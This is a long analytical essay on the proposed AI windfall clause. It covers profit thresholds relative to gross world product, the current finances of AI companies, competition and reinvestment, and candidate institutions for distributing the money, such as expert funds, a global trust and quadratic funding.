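| Valenti's version: 1% rate from 0.25% of GWP, 25% rate from 1% | $1.29 trillion | $48 billion | $32 billion |
| 20% rate from 0.5% of GWP | $1.16 trillion | $666 billion | $51 billion |
| All thresholds cut to a tenth | $2.79 trillion | $1.16 trillion | $1.04 trillion |

Valenti gives the 1% rate as an illustration, and the table assumes that it applies until profits reach 1% of GWP. On that assumption, his version widens the gap. A single company would pay 27 times as much as five, because the 25% rate still begins at 1% of GWP and none of the five companies earns more than that.

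Starting the 20% rate at 0.5% of GWP works much better. It raises the single company's payment by only 12% but multiplies the five companies' combined payment by more than 11, so the single company pays less than twice as much as the five, instead of 18 times as much. But if ten companies each earn 0.5%, none of their profit is charged at the 20% rate. Any boundary has this weakness, so a drafter would have to guess how many companies will share the market.

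Cutting every threshold to a tenth covers all three cases but makes the clause more like an ordinary charge on large companies. The 20% rate would begin at profits of $128 billion. A company with $256 billion in profits would owe about $27 billion a year, compared with $1.3 billion under the 2020 schedule. The change would raise far more money in a competitive AI industry, but it would also make the promise much more expensive to sign.

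A flat rate is the only simple design that collects the same total regardless of how many companies earn the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues mention an informal precedent, the "5 percent club" of leading US firms that gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity in the 1960s and 1970s. At that rate, AI profits of $6.4 trillion would produce $320 billion, whether one company earned them or fifty did. This is more than five times what the 2020 schedule collects from five equal companies and less than a third of what it collects from one. But a flat rate applies from the first dollar of profit, without the protection that the high thresholds give companies.

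Starting the 20% rate at a lower profit level seems the most promising of these options, because it greatly increases what a handful of large companies would pay without affecting most businesses. It would still collect little from a market with ten or more equal competitors.

### If the world economy grows

AI might also change the size of the economy. If GWP doubled to $256 trillion and a company kept its 5% share, its profits would double. Its payment would also double, to $2.07 trillion, so the average rate would stay at 16.2%. If the company's profits grew more slowly than GWP, its share would shrink and the rate would fall, as the table shows for a company that starts with $6.4 trillion.

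| Change in profits while GWP doubles | New profits | Share of GWP | Annual payment | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple | $19.2 trillion | 7.5% | $3.35 trillion | 17.5% |
| Double | $12.8 trillion | 5% | $2.07 trillion | 16.2% |
| Rise by half | $9.6 trillion | 3.75% | $1.43 trillion | 14.9% |
| No change | $6.4 trillion | 2.5% | $791 billion | 12.4% |

Profits would have to rise by about 19% to keep the payment at its original $1.04 trillion. The effect is fairly mild because the company is so far above the 1% line. For a company nearer the line, as in the 2060 example, a doubled economy can cut the payment by more than 90%.

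Ordinary growth raises the thresholds too. In April, the IMF forecast that world output would reach $158 trillion in 2031, which would put the 1% line at $1.58 trillion. Voronoi's *The World Economy in 2040, in One Chart* (2026) reports that the Centre for Economics and Business Research, a consultancy, projects output of $227 trillion for 2040. A company with $2.56 trillion in profits in that economy would owe about $78 billion, compared with $268 billion today.

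Some of that growth is inflation, since the projection uses each year's prices. If real output grew, a company whose profits only kept up with inflation would have a smaller share of GWP and so face a lower rate. If the growth were all inflation, a company with a constant share would owe more dollars each year, but the payment would buy no more than before.

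## Whether any company's profits would reach the threshold

No company has come close to earning 1% of gross world product (GWP), which would be about $1.28 trillion this year. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues found that only Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1% of GWP, the level at which the schedule's 1% rate begins. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06%.

Several technology companies have since passed the lower threshold. The table compares pre-tax profits from the companies' annual accounts with GWP for 2025, or for 2024 in Aramco's case.

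| Company | Financial year ending | Pre-tax profit | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | December 2024 | about $200 billion | about 0.2% |
| Alphabet (Google) | December 2025 | $159 billion | 0.13% |
| Nvidia | January 2026 | $141 billion | 0.12% |
| Apple | September 2025 | $133 billion | 0.11% |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | $124 billion | 0.10% |

All five are in the 1% bracket, though Microsoft is barely in it. If the four American companies had signed the clause, they would have owed about $830 million between them. Part of the rise since 2020 comes from a difference in measurement, because the 2020 figures seem to be profits after tax, although the report defines profit as income before tax. Apple's profit before tax was already about 0.085% of gross world product in 2018.

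These companies are still far from a windfall. To reach this year's 1% threshold, Alphabet would have to multiply its profits by eight, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, by nine.

### The finances of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because neither makes an annual profit. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) reported from audited accounts that OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025. Most of that was a non-cash charge related to a change in its ownership structure. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion on revenue of about $13 billion, according to 赵's *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, a Chinese account of the Financial Times's reporting.

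OpenAI has grown quickly since. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that the company's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its adjusted operating loss rose more slowly, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

Anthropic is closer to breaking even. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. Its operating losses over those nine months were about $1.3 billion. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), and then lost $567 million in the third. Third-quarter costs included about $2 billion to match charitable donations,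 without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

Anthropic's net loss for the same nine months was far larger, at $104 billion. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment for financing agreements. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, loans that investors can exchange for shares. As the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss.

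This affects how a windfall clause should define profit. The 2020 report's definition includes such charges, so a signatory could report an enormous loss because investors valued it more highly. A contract based on operating profit would avoid the problem, but it would also leave out real income from investments.

The companies' own forecasts do not suggest a windfall soon. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it expects its losses to continue as it invests in growth. OpenAI's projections are harder to interpret. It put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), but the two figures may refer to different dates.

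Investors' forecasts are higher but still well below 1% of GWP. Before Anthropic went public, PitchBook (2026), a provider of investment data, calculated that the company would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. It would also need a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, of 40% to 50%. Even the top of both ranges gives a gross profit of $225 billion, from which Anthropic would still have to pay for research and sales staff. That is about 0.15% of the GWP that the IMF's forecasts imply for 2030. Shareholders could therefore earn high returns while the clause required almost no payment.

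With a 40% profit margin, a company would need $3.2 trillion in annual revenue to reach today's threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP). That is 47 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters. At that pace, it would cross the threshold during 2029, even allowing for GWP growth. If its revenue doubled every year, it would cross around 2032. These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they assume steady growth and a 40% margin. Anthropic's growth had already slowed from 144% in the previous quarter, and its margin has not yet come close to 40%.

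### What could take one company past 1%

Selling software to businesses is unlikely to produce a windfall, because companies spend too little on it. They spend far more on wages. The International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive roughly half of the world's income, which is about $64 trillion a year in a $128 trillion economy. A company that sold a substitute for much of their work would have a market large enough for a windfall.

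How much of that money it could keep as profit depends on four things: how much of the work AI takes over, what AI companies charge compared with the wages they replace, the company's share of those sales, and its profit margin. A rough estimate of its profits as a share of GWP multiplies them together:

profit share = 0.5 × work automated × price relative to wages × market share × margin

The values in the table are illustrations, and they leave out any new work that AI might do.

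| Scenario | Work automated | Price relative to wages | Market share | Margin | Profit (% of GWP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited automation | 5% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 0.03 |
| Wide automation, strong competition | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% | 0.075 |
| Wide automation, one clear leader | 30% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Wide automation, near-monopoly | 50% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 4.4 |

To reach the threshold, a company needs both wide automation and weak competition. In the second scenario AI does half of all human work, ten times as much as in the first, but the company's profits are only two and a half times as large. In the third scenario AI does less of the work, but the company earns 16 times as much because it can charge more and has a larger share of the market.

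The advantage of size that O'Keefe and colleagues described might weaken competition, because the company with the most customers can spread the cost of training a model most widely. Anthropic's accounts offer some support for this. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar of computing costs in the last quarter of 2025 and more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the number of business customers paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900.

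Better products and temporary shortages may have contributed to the improvement alongside size. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and donations, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, even though revenue grew by almost half. If size alone raised margins, that growth should have raised them further.

The other possible source of market power is a lasting lead. If a company's AI could do most of its research, a small advantage might grow, because the better system would also be better at designing its successor. That company could stay ahead for years while rivals sold products that few customers wanted. So far, commercial leads have been short. OpenAI had almost three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was ahead, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion. The figures aren't fully comparable,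 because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf and OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, but the change in positions is probably too large for this to explain it.

### What growth forecasts imply

Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to output vary widely, and so does the profit that one company could plausibly earn. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimated that AI would add about 1% to US output over ten years. If the same were true of the whole world, a company would have to keep the entire gain as profit to reach the 1% threshold. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that AI could add 7% to world output over ten years, in which case one company would need to keep about 15% of the gain.

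Both estimates date from a time when AI systems could do much less than they can now. They are also an imperfect guide to profits, because a company can earn money by taking over existing work without making the economy larger. If an employer replaces $100 of wages with $60 of AI services that produce the same output, the AI company gains $60 in revenue and total output is unchanged. A windfall is therefore possible even with modest growth, as long as workers lose much of what AI companies gain. Concern about this kind of redistribution was behind the clause.

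At the other extreme, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, considered whether AI that could replace human labour might make the economy grow by 30% a year or more. They found this plausible but did not think high confidence was warranted. At 30% a year, GWP doubles in less than three years, and so does the threshold of 1% of GWP. Such growth would make trillion-dollar profits much more likely, but a company would get closer to the threshold only if its profits grew by more than 30% a year and so became a larger share of output.

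### Competition and falling prices

AI companies have found it hard to keep prices up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

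Part of the pressure comes from models that anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Any company with enough computers can offer such a model without paying for the research behind it. A leading company can therefore charge a high price only for work that the free models can't yet do, and it has to keep spending on research to stay ahead of them.

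Lower prices do not necessarily mean lower revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it was a year earlier, so customers bought far more as AI became cheaper and better. Dina reports that price cuts also helped OpenAI regain momentum. But both companies still make operating losses despite their growing sales. To earn a windfall, one of them would also have to stop passing most of its cost savings on to customers, and it can't do that while a rival is ready to undercut it.

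A three-month lead could become more valuable if AI research sped up, because three months might then separate a system that could replace most office workers from one that could not. Customers would pay a great deal for the better system, but a windfall requires high profits over a full year. A company would need either a series of such leads or enough computing power to serve the whole market before the others caught up.

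### Who keeps the gains from new technology

History suggests that customers will receive most of the benefit from AI. The economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators kept only about 2% of the gains from new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the technology or drove down its price, so the rest of the gains reached the public as cheaper and better products. If an AI company also kept 2%, its technology would have to produce benefits worth half of GWP, or $64 trillion a year, before the company earned 1% of GWP.

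That calculation probably makes a windfall look less likely than it is. The 2% is an average for the whole economy, including many industries in which ideas are easy to copy, and the most successful companies have kept a much larger share. Nordhaus also counted only the extra profit from innovation, above a normal return on capital, whereas the clause applies to all profit. A company that owned $12.8 trillion of data centres and earned an ordinary 10% on them would reach the 1% line without any extra profit.

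Even if AI produces very large profits, they may go to companies that never signed the clause. AI developers now pass much of their revenue to the companies that supply their computing power. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or about 48 cents of each dollar it took in. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17.2 billion in 2025, more than its revenue for the year. Zhao reports that $10.6 billion of this was for research, thought to be mostly the cost of training models.

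Anthropic's commitments suggest that such payments will continue. It has agreed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. In October, when its main infrastructure contracts still totaled $630 billion, Tully noted that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount and must pay it regardless of customer demand. Williams estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recover what it has agreed to spend.

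Some of that money passes through the cloud companies to the makers of chips. According to Tully, chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. This helps to explain why Nvidia already earns enough to be in the 1% bracket while the AI companies that rent its chips from cloud companies make losses. If chips later became plentiful, the scarce input might be electricity or land with a grid connection, and its owners could raise prices until they received much of the profit.

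A clause signed only by AI developers would miss all of this income. The 2020 report's definition of a firm is wider, covering any entity that "builds or utilizes" AI systems capable of generating windfall profits. It would include a cloud company or a bank that used AI to dominate its industry. It would include a chip maker only if the company also built or used such systems, and it would exclude a landlord who only rented out a site. In practice, companies whose reputations would gain little from AI ethics would have the least reason to sign.

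The company most likely to earn a windfall may therefore be one that supplies itself. Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and builds its own models, so it keeps profits that OpenAI and Anthropic pay to others. It also collects money from its rivals. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic has started to buy some of its own chips, which could let it keep more of its revenue in the long run but requires it to spend much more now.

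### How reinvestment keeps reported profit low

A company can lawfully become enormous without reporting much profit, because spending on growth counts as a cost. Amazon had sales of $89 billion in 2014, 20 years after its founding, but reported a net loss of $241 million, largely because it kept investing in new warehouses, products and services.

How quickly spending reduces profit depends on what the company buys. US accounting rules require companies to count rented computing and most research spending as costs in the year they incur them. A company that builds a data centre spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. AI developers have so far relied mainly on research and rented computing, which reduce profit at once. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research in 2025, about $1.7 billion less than its operating loss.

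Suppose a company has $3 trillion in sales and spends $1 trillion serving its existing customers. That leaves $2 trillion, well above the windfall threshold. If it spends $1.9 trillion on research and rented computing, it reports a profit of $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of GWP, and owes nothing. If it instead spends the $1.9 trillion on data centres that should last five years, it counts only $380 billion as a cost in the first year. It then reports a profit of $1.62 trillion and owes about $80 billion.

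If the spending continues, building data centres exposes a company to the clause only temporarily. By the fifth year, a company that spent $1.9 trillion on them every year would be deducting a fifth of each of the five years' spending. Those charges would total $1.9 trillion, and with the same sales its reported profit would be back to $100 billion.

A company that keeps $2 trillion in the bank instead of paying dividends has still made a $2 trillion profit. Only spending reduces that profit, and a company can seldom keep spending such sums well indefinitely. Successful investments produce more income, and shareholders will probably want a return at some point. Concentrating profits in a few years could also raise the total bill, because the 2020 schedule does not average profits across years.

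The delay could nevertheless be long. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, which makes it hard for outside investors to demand a change of policy. Job losses to AI may also peak during the years of heaviest investment, in which case the clause would start to pay only after the money was most needed.

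A contract could add some of the spending on growth back to profits when calculating what a company owed. That would make the clause harder to avoid, but a signatory might owe cash it had already spent. It would also put signatories at a disadvantage in research, which O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid. The parties would have to agree on which spending was for growth, and an AI company could describe much of its ordinary work as either research or maintenance. Reinvestment also differs from moving profits to another company to escape the contract, because the money has actually been spent.

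### The objection that the clause would never be triggered

These obstacles support the objection that the clause is an empty promise because no company will ever earn 1% of GWP. To earn that much, an AI company would need to automate a large part of the world's work, hold off its competitors, keep profits that now go to its suppliers, and eventually stop reinvesting its profits. A company could be praised for signing while expecting never to pay.

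O'Keefe and colleagues largely accept that no company's profits are likely to reach the threshold, since they designed the clause for a narrow set of unlikely scenarios. They argue that these scenarios would be extraordinarily disruptive if they happened, and that a promise that costs nothing until then is a reasonable precaution.

Even if the chance of a windfall were 1% and the winning company earned 5% of GWP, the expected payment in that year would be about $10 billion, for a contract that cost little to write. Signing would therefore be worthwhile unless it had hidden drawbacks. The most serious would be political. If governments treated the clause as a reason to delay taxes or support for workers, the public could lose dependable help in exchange for a promise that was unlikely to pay.

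Critics also cannot easily make both this objection and the complaint that the clause would ruin the companies that signed it, because a company that will almost certainly never have to pay gives up very little by signing.

The objection is weakest for the lower (1%) bracket, because several large technology companies already earn enough to owe something under it. If they signed, the practice period this bracket is meant to provide could begin at once. OpenAI and Anthropic would not yet take part even if they signed, since they have no annual profits to share.

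## Who would receive the money and who would decide

A company has to sign a windfall clause with a particular body, the distributor, because it cannot sign a contract with humanity at large. The distributor needs a bank account to receive the money and the right to sue if the money does not arrive. A clause could name one distributor or several.

The distributor also needs to be independent of the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) proposes putting 5% of the company's shares into a fund, subject to stockholder approval. The fund might donate to nonprofits or make "direct distributions to specific populations". But it would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic has not settled who will benefit or how the fund will be governed. The fund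 could do a great deal of good, but because Anthropic would be both its donor and its owner, it is hard to see who could insist that the money go to anyone in particular.

### What the 2020 report asks of a distributor

O'Keefe and colleagues look for effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and acceptance by firms. They define effectiveness in its broadest sense as doing the most expected good with each dollar, and more narrowly as repairing the harm that AI itself does, such as unemployment. Under the broad definition, the money would probably go to someone like a child at risk of malaria, and under the narrow one to someone like a translator who had lost her job to AI.

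The distributor also needs a rule for dividing money between countries, and *The Windfall Clause* leaves open whether to count states or people. If a company with profits of 2% of gross world product (GWP) paid its $268 billion in equal shares to the 193 members of the United Nations, each would get about $1.4 billion, or roughly $1 for each person in India and more than $100,000 for each person in Tuvalu.

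Accountability matters because the clause is partly meant to limit how far powerful people can steer the money. Its proposers suggest written reasons for major decisions, a rule that at least two people approve every transaction, rewards for whistleblowers, and outside review. Decision-makers could also have enforceable legal duties to the people they serve.

On legitimacy, *The Windfall Clause* starts from the principle that everyone should have some voice in a scheme that claims to benefit everyone. People might elect some of the decision-makers, international organisations might influence the spending, or individuals might have the right to challenge it in court. The paper acknowledges that none of this is easy with eight billion people.

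Companies also have to find the distributor acceptable, or they won't sign. Public credit for their generosity would help persuade them. The report also suggests giving them some influence over the spending, which conflicts with the wish to keep powerful actors away from it. Letting a company suggest projects would do little harm, but a veto would leave it in control of much of the money it had given away.

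### A fund run by experts

O'Keefe and colleagues outline three possible distributors of the money, which a clause could combine. One is the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, in which the company pays the money to a board of managers with expertise in fields such as public health, economics and psychology. The managers look for projects that improve welfare at the lowest cost, judge them on empirical evidence, and make grants.

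Most of the design is meant to prevent corruption. The managers would come from and live in different countries, and they could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own countries. Several managers would have to agree to each grant. The fund could also cap the amount that any one grant or nation received, to limit how much a government could take if it gained control of one manager.

The managers might also vote anonymously. This makes bribery less attractive, because the briber can't check how a manager voted, but it makes it harder to hold managers responsible for bad decisions.

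As a further safeguard, the report borrows the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that a charity's charter give an outside party the right to monitor the charity's managers and sue them. In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

The main weakness of these rules is legitimacy. They might stop managers from stealing, but they give the public no say in what counts as welfare. For example, the report leaves open whether the fund should count the welfare of animals or future generations, and evidence about cost-effectiveness cannot answer that. Spending money where it does the most good would also concentrate it in the poorest countries. To keep other countries' support, the report suggests guaranteeing projects in every country a set amount, perhaps in proportion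 to population. This would make the fund less effective by its own standard.

A broadly similar grant-making programme already exists on a much smaller scale. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* describes funding for independent measurement of AI's economic effects, help for workers and communities, and new ways to share the gains.

### A trust for everyone

In the second sketch, the company pays a trust in which every living person, or perhaps every adult, has an equal share. Trustees decide how much to distribute now and how much to invest for later. The report calls this the Windfall Trust, a name that a real organisation later adopted.

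Beneficiaries could sue to enforce the trustees' legal duties. The clause could guard against a government seizing the money by setting up trusts in several countries and cutting off payments to any trust that became corrupt.

Its weakness is that equal ownership gives each owner very little power. Nobody would hire a lawyer to protect $33 a year, each person's share of that $268 billion, so the trust would probably need a paid watchdog like the one Manne proposed. The sketch doesn't provide for beneficiaries to elect the trustees. The trust would also pay a billionaire as much as a subsistence farmer. O'Keefe and colleagues leave for later how to administer a trust for so many people.

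To appeal to companies, the paper suggests that the trust could offer to buy the signatory or its assets, perhaps with the consent of most beneficiaries, which would return some of the money to the company's investors. At a price of ten times annual profits, the trust would need about 95 years of payments from a company earning 2% of GWP to buy that company, even if it gave nothing away in the meantime.

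### A fund that uses AI for development

The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include targets on poverty, hunger and health. The company would pay an oversight body, which would divide the money among specialised teams, or "pods", and close those that performed badly. The oversight body's board might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

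Each pod would cover a field, such as health sciences or infrastructure, because a pod for every goal would duplicate work on related problems. Pods could hire researchers, create training data or pay for computing power. One proposed pod would address AI's effects without having to use AI, by paying people who have lost their jobs to automation to do socially useful work.

Governments have already agreed on the goals, which gives this fund a better claim to legitimacy than a board that chooses its own. Its weakness is that its mandate is to use AI, whatever the need, so it would be a roundabout way to provide something like a village well.

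AI companies could also benefit from the arrangement, since they might sit on the oversight body and a signatory could deduct donated services from what it owed. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow the deduction only when a pod asked for the services, but the contract would still have to set their value. If a company charged $10 billion for computing that cost it $4 billion to supply, deducting the full price would save it $6 billion compared with paying cash.

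### The Windfall Trust organisation

Anna Yelizarova led the effort to turn the second sketch into an institution while working at the Future of Life Institute, according to her staff profile there. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes her early plan for a set of legal entities that could receive money under a windfall clause and run a global basic income even if no windfall came. The candidates included a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Singapore company limited by guarantee and a waqf, the Islamic form of permanent charitable endowment. A prototype would take about a year, and anything more sophisticated would take more than five.

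By late 2024, the Future of Life Institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. Adrian Brown is its founder and chief executive, according to *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from CSIS, a Washington think tank. He was previously the founding executive director of the Centre for Public Impact in London. Yelizarova is a founding researcher at the nonprofit.

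The Windfall Trust has since moved towards advising governments. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a structured collection of policy proposals for economic disruption from AI and says the trust wants to help countries write their own preparedness plans. The trust also runs small scenario workshops for economists, AI researchers and officials, which are spreading across several cities and continents, according to its job advert *Events Producer*. None of this work requires the trust to hold or distribute money, so a company that wanted to sign a windfall clause today would still need to find or create an organisation to do so.

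The Windfall Trust's funding also raises a question about its independence. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the trust among 14 projects that will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's services. The grant supports working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and another on international coordination. An equal split would give each project only about $71,000 in cash. Taking such a grant is normal for a research group, but a body that might one day have to sue OpenAI for billions should probably not depend on OpenAI's grants.

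### The rising income floor

*The Missing Institution*, an essay by Yelizarova, keeps the plan for a global fund and proposes regular payments to individuals from AI wealth. The payments would begin in the poorest communities and spread as the fund grew, gradually raising the minimum income. Starting with whole communities would also mean the fund didn't have to measure each person's income in places where few people have payslips.

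Unlike the 2020 sketch, which gave everyone equal shares, this plan would pay the poorest people first. Everyone would have a claim, but most people would have to wait for their first payment, and if the fund stayed small they would never receive one. An office worker in a rich country who lost her job to AI would be among the last to be paid. The fund would do more good per dollar this way, but it would offer little protection against automation to the people most likely to lose their jobs to it first.

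Yelizarova compares two existing dividends. Alaska typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, but residents own no part of the fund, and the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects those payments, and children's shares stay in trust until they are adults. Yelizarova wants a global dividend to give people a similarly durable legal claim.

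However, people may not keep a claim they can sell. When Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many needed cash and sold them cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs. Yelizarova concludes that people need to understand and trust such a scheme before it holds much wealth. A simpler precaution would be to make the claims impossible to sell.

She also thinks the original windfall clause is "likely insufficient" to pay for all this, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. Her alternatives include public stakes in AI companies, taxes paid into an international fund, and a fee that companies would pay to keep their access to advanced AI after replacing much of their workforce.

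### Global or national

O'Keefe and colleagues treat global distribution as the sensible default, since the problems are global and the likely signatories are in a few rich countries. Yelizarova points out that the countries most exposed to disruption often have the weakest tax bases to deal with it. She cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world GDP by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion would reach the Global South outside China.

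Recent political proposals are mostly national. Byrne (2026), a British member of parliament, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine*. Americans are debating a sovereign wealth fund for AI, which would be a government-owned investment fund. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

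National schemes have advantages. A government already has lists of its citizens and ways to pay them, and it has a democratic legitimacy that no private distributor has, because voters can remove it. A global distributor could use some of these systems by paying governments, and the 2020 report allows for that where they would spend the money better. But many of the people in greatest need live under governments that are corrupt or barely function, so the distributor would have to reach them some other way.

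### Cash or public goods

Sharing a windfall as cash would help poor people and let them decide how to spend it, so a distributor would have less to get wrong. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue against spending everything on a universal basic income. They cite analyses by the charity evaluator GiveWell in which deworming and malaria prevention did more good per dollar than cash. People who receive cash also tend to underspend on public goods, such as basic research, because everyone benefits no matter who pays. And a universal payment is a poor way to target people whom AI has harmed.

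The GiveWell comparison is more persuasive for small payments than for large ones. Bed nets and deworming pills are cheap, and a distributor with $268 billion a year would soon buy all that people could use. It would then have to compare cash with the next-best programs.

The authors are enthusiastic about a method called Liberal Radicalism, which lets people direct money to public goods themselves. Individuals contribute to projects they like, and a central fund tops up each project according to the formula

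total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If 100 people give a project $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, and the project receives the square of that sum, $10,000, of which the fund supplies $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and the fund adds nothing. The method therefore rewards broad support far more than a single large gift. It fails if one donor can pose as 100 people, so the distributor would need a reliable way to tell real individuals apart, as it would if it paid everyone cash.

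### Sharing profits without sharing control

A windfall clause could pay everyone on Earth and still leave a few executives in control of powerful AI, deciding which customers to serve, which governments to work with and how much risk to take. The Collective Intelligence Project objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has made wealth extremely concentrated. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies for a world with artificial general intelligence. It considers people's agency and democratic power separately from their welfare, which a dividend could improve without giving anyone more power over AI.

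O'Keefe and colleagues sympathise with the objection and acknowledge that they largely avoid the question of control. They consider it more complex than the question of profit, with its own legal, economic and philosophical problems, and accept that a proper study might favour distributing control fully. They argue only that the benefits of the technology should be shared widely, and hope this will be a useful starting point for the larger debate. But they firmly believe that the power to decide who benefits should not stay in private hands.

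The clause shares profits but not control of the technology, which is a fair limit for one contract, since few companies would sign a clause that also required them to surrender their technology. But the payments could still influence how AI companies are regulated. If a regulator's new rules halved a company's profits from 2% of gross world product to 1%, the distributor would lose 96% of its income, and everyone who relied on its payments would have a reason to oppose the rules. The paper acknowledges that citizens would have to weigh regulation against a smaller windfall. It also notes that organisations funded by the clause could counter the company's lobbying. A distributor with a large endowment could afford to do that much more easily than one that spent each year's payment as it came in.

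The report considers a more direct way to share control, which it calls a Sovereign Automation Fund. A government or nonprofit would buy shares in AI companies and give each person dividends and a vote that they could not sell. The shares would be extremely expensive, and directors could resist the purchase with a "poison pill", which dilutes a buyer's stake once it passes a set level, often only 10–15%. O'Keefe and colleagues say Alphabet's corporate structure would make a meaningful stake impossible to buy.

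## Why a company would sign, and when

A company that signs a windfall clause promises to give away part of any extreme profits, which it may never earn, and hopes for benefits that start soon after it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues list goodwill, easier recruitment, and less risk that a government will tax the company harshly or seize it. They expect these benefits to outweigh the cost, but call this an empirical prediction. The evidence for it comes from other kinds of corporate generosity.

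### The benefits and the evidence for them

Research on corporate social responsibility, meaning what companies do for society beyond their legal duties, gives some support to the case for goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues cite reviews in which companies with better social records tend to do better financially and carry less market risk. They describe a "virtuous cycle" in which a good reputation raises profits and higher profits pay for more good works. But the correlation could arise solely because companies give more when they are already doing well. David Vogel, whom they cite as a dissenter, thought that social responsibility paid only for some companies, such as those that build their brand on it and those prominent enough to attract activists. A leading AI company plausibly belongs to the second group.

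Most of this research concerns things companies have already done, but a windfall clause may require nothing of them for decades. Customers would have to reward a company today for a donation it might make in a future they may not expect. The report accepts that the goodwill depends on convincing people the company means it, which is hard.

On recruitment, the report cites Nyborg and Zhang (2013), who found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Novak and Bilinski found that executives in alcohol, gambling and tobacco earned 30% more than those in other industries. These studies compare companies at opposite ends of the scale, which may differ in other ways, so they don't show that signing one contract would cut an AI company's wages by anything like 38%. Experiments are better at isolating causes, and some have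 linked corporate giving to greater effort by workers.

AI researchers have shown that they care how their employers behave. In 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. A group of tech workers credited pressure from employees. That dispute was about how customers would use the technology, and staff may care less about who receives the profits. They may also own shares, so a windfall clause would give away some of their own money.

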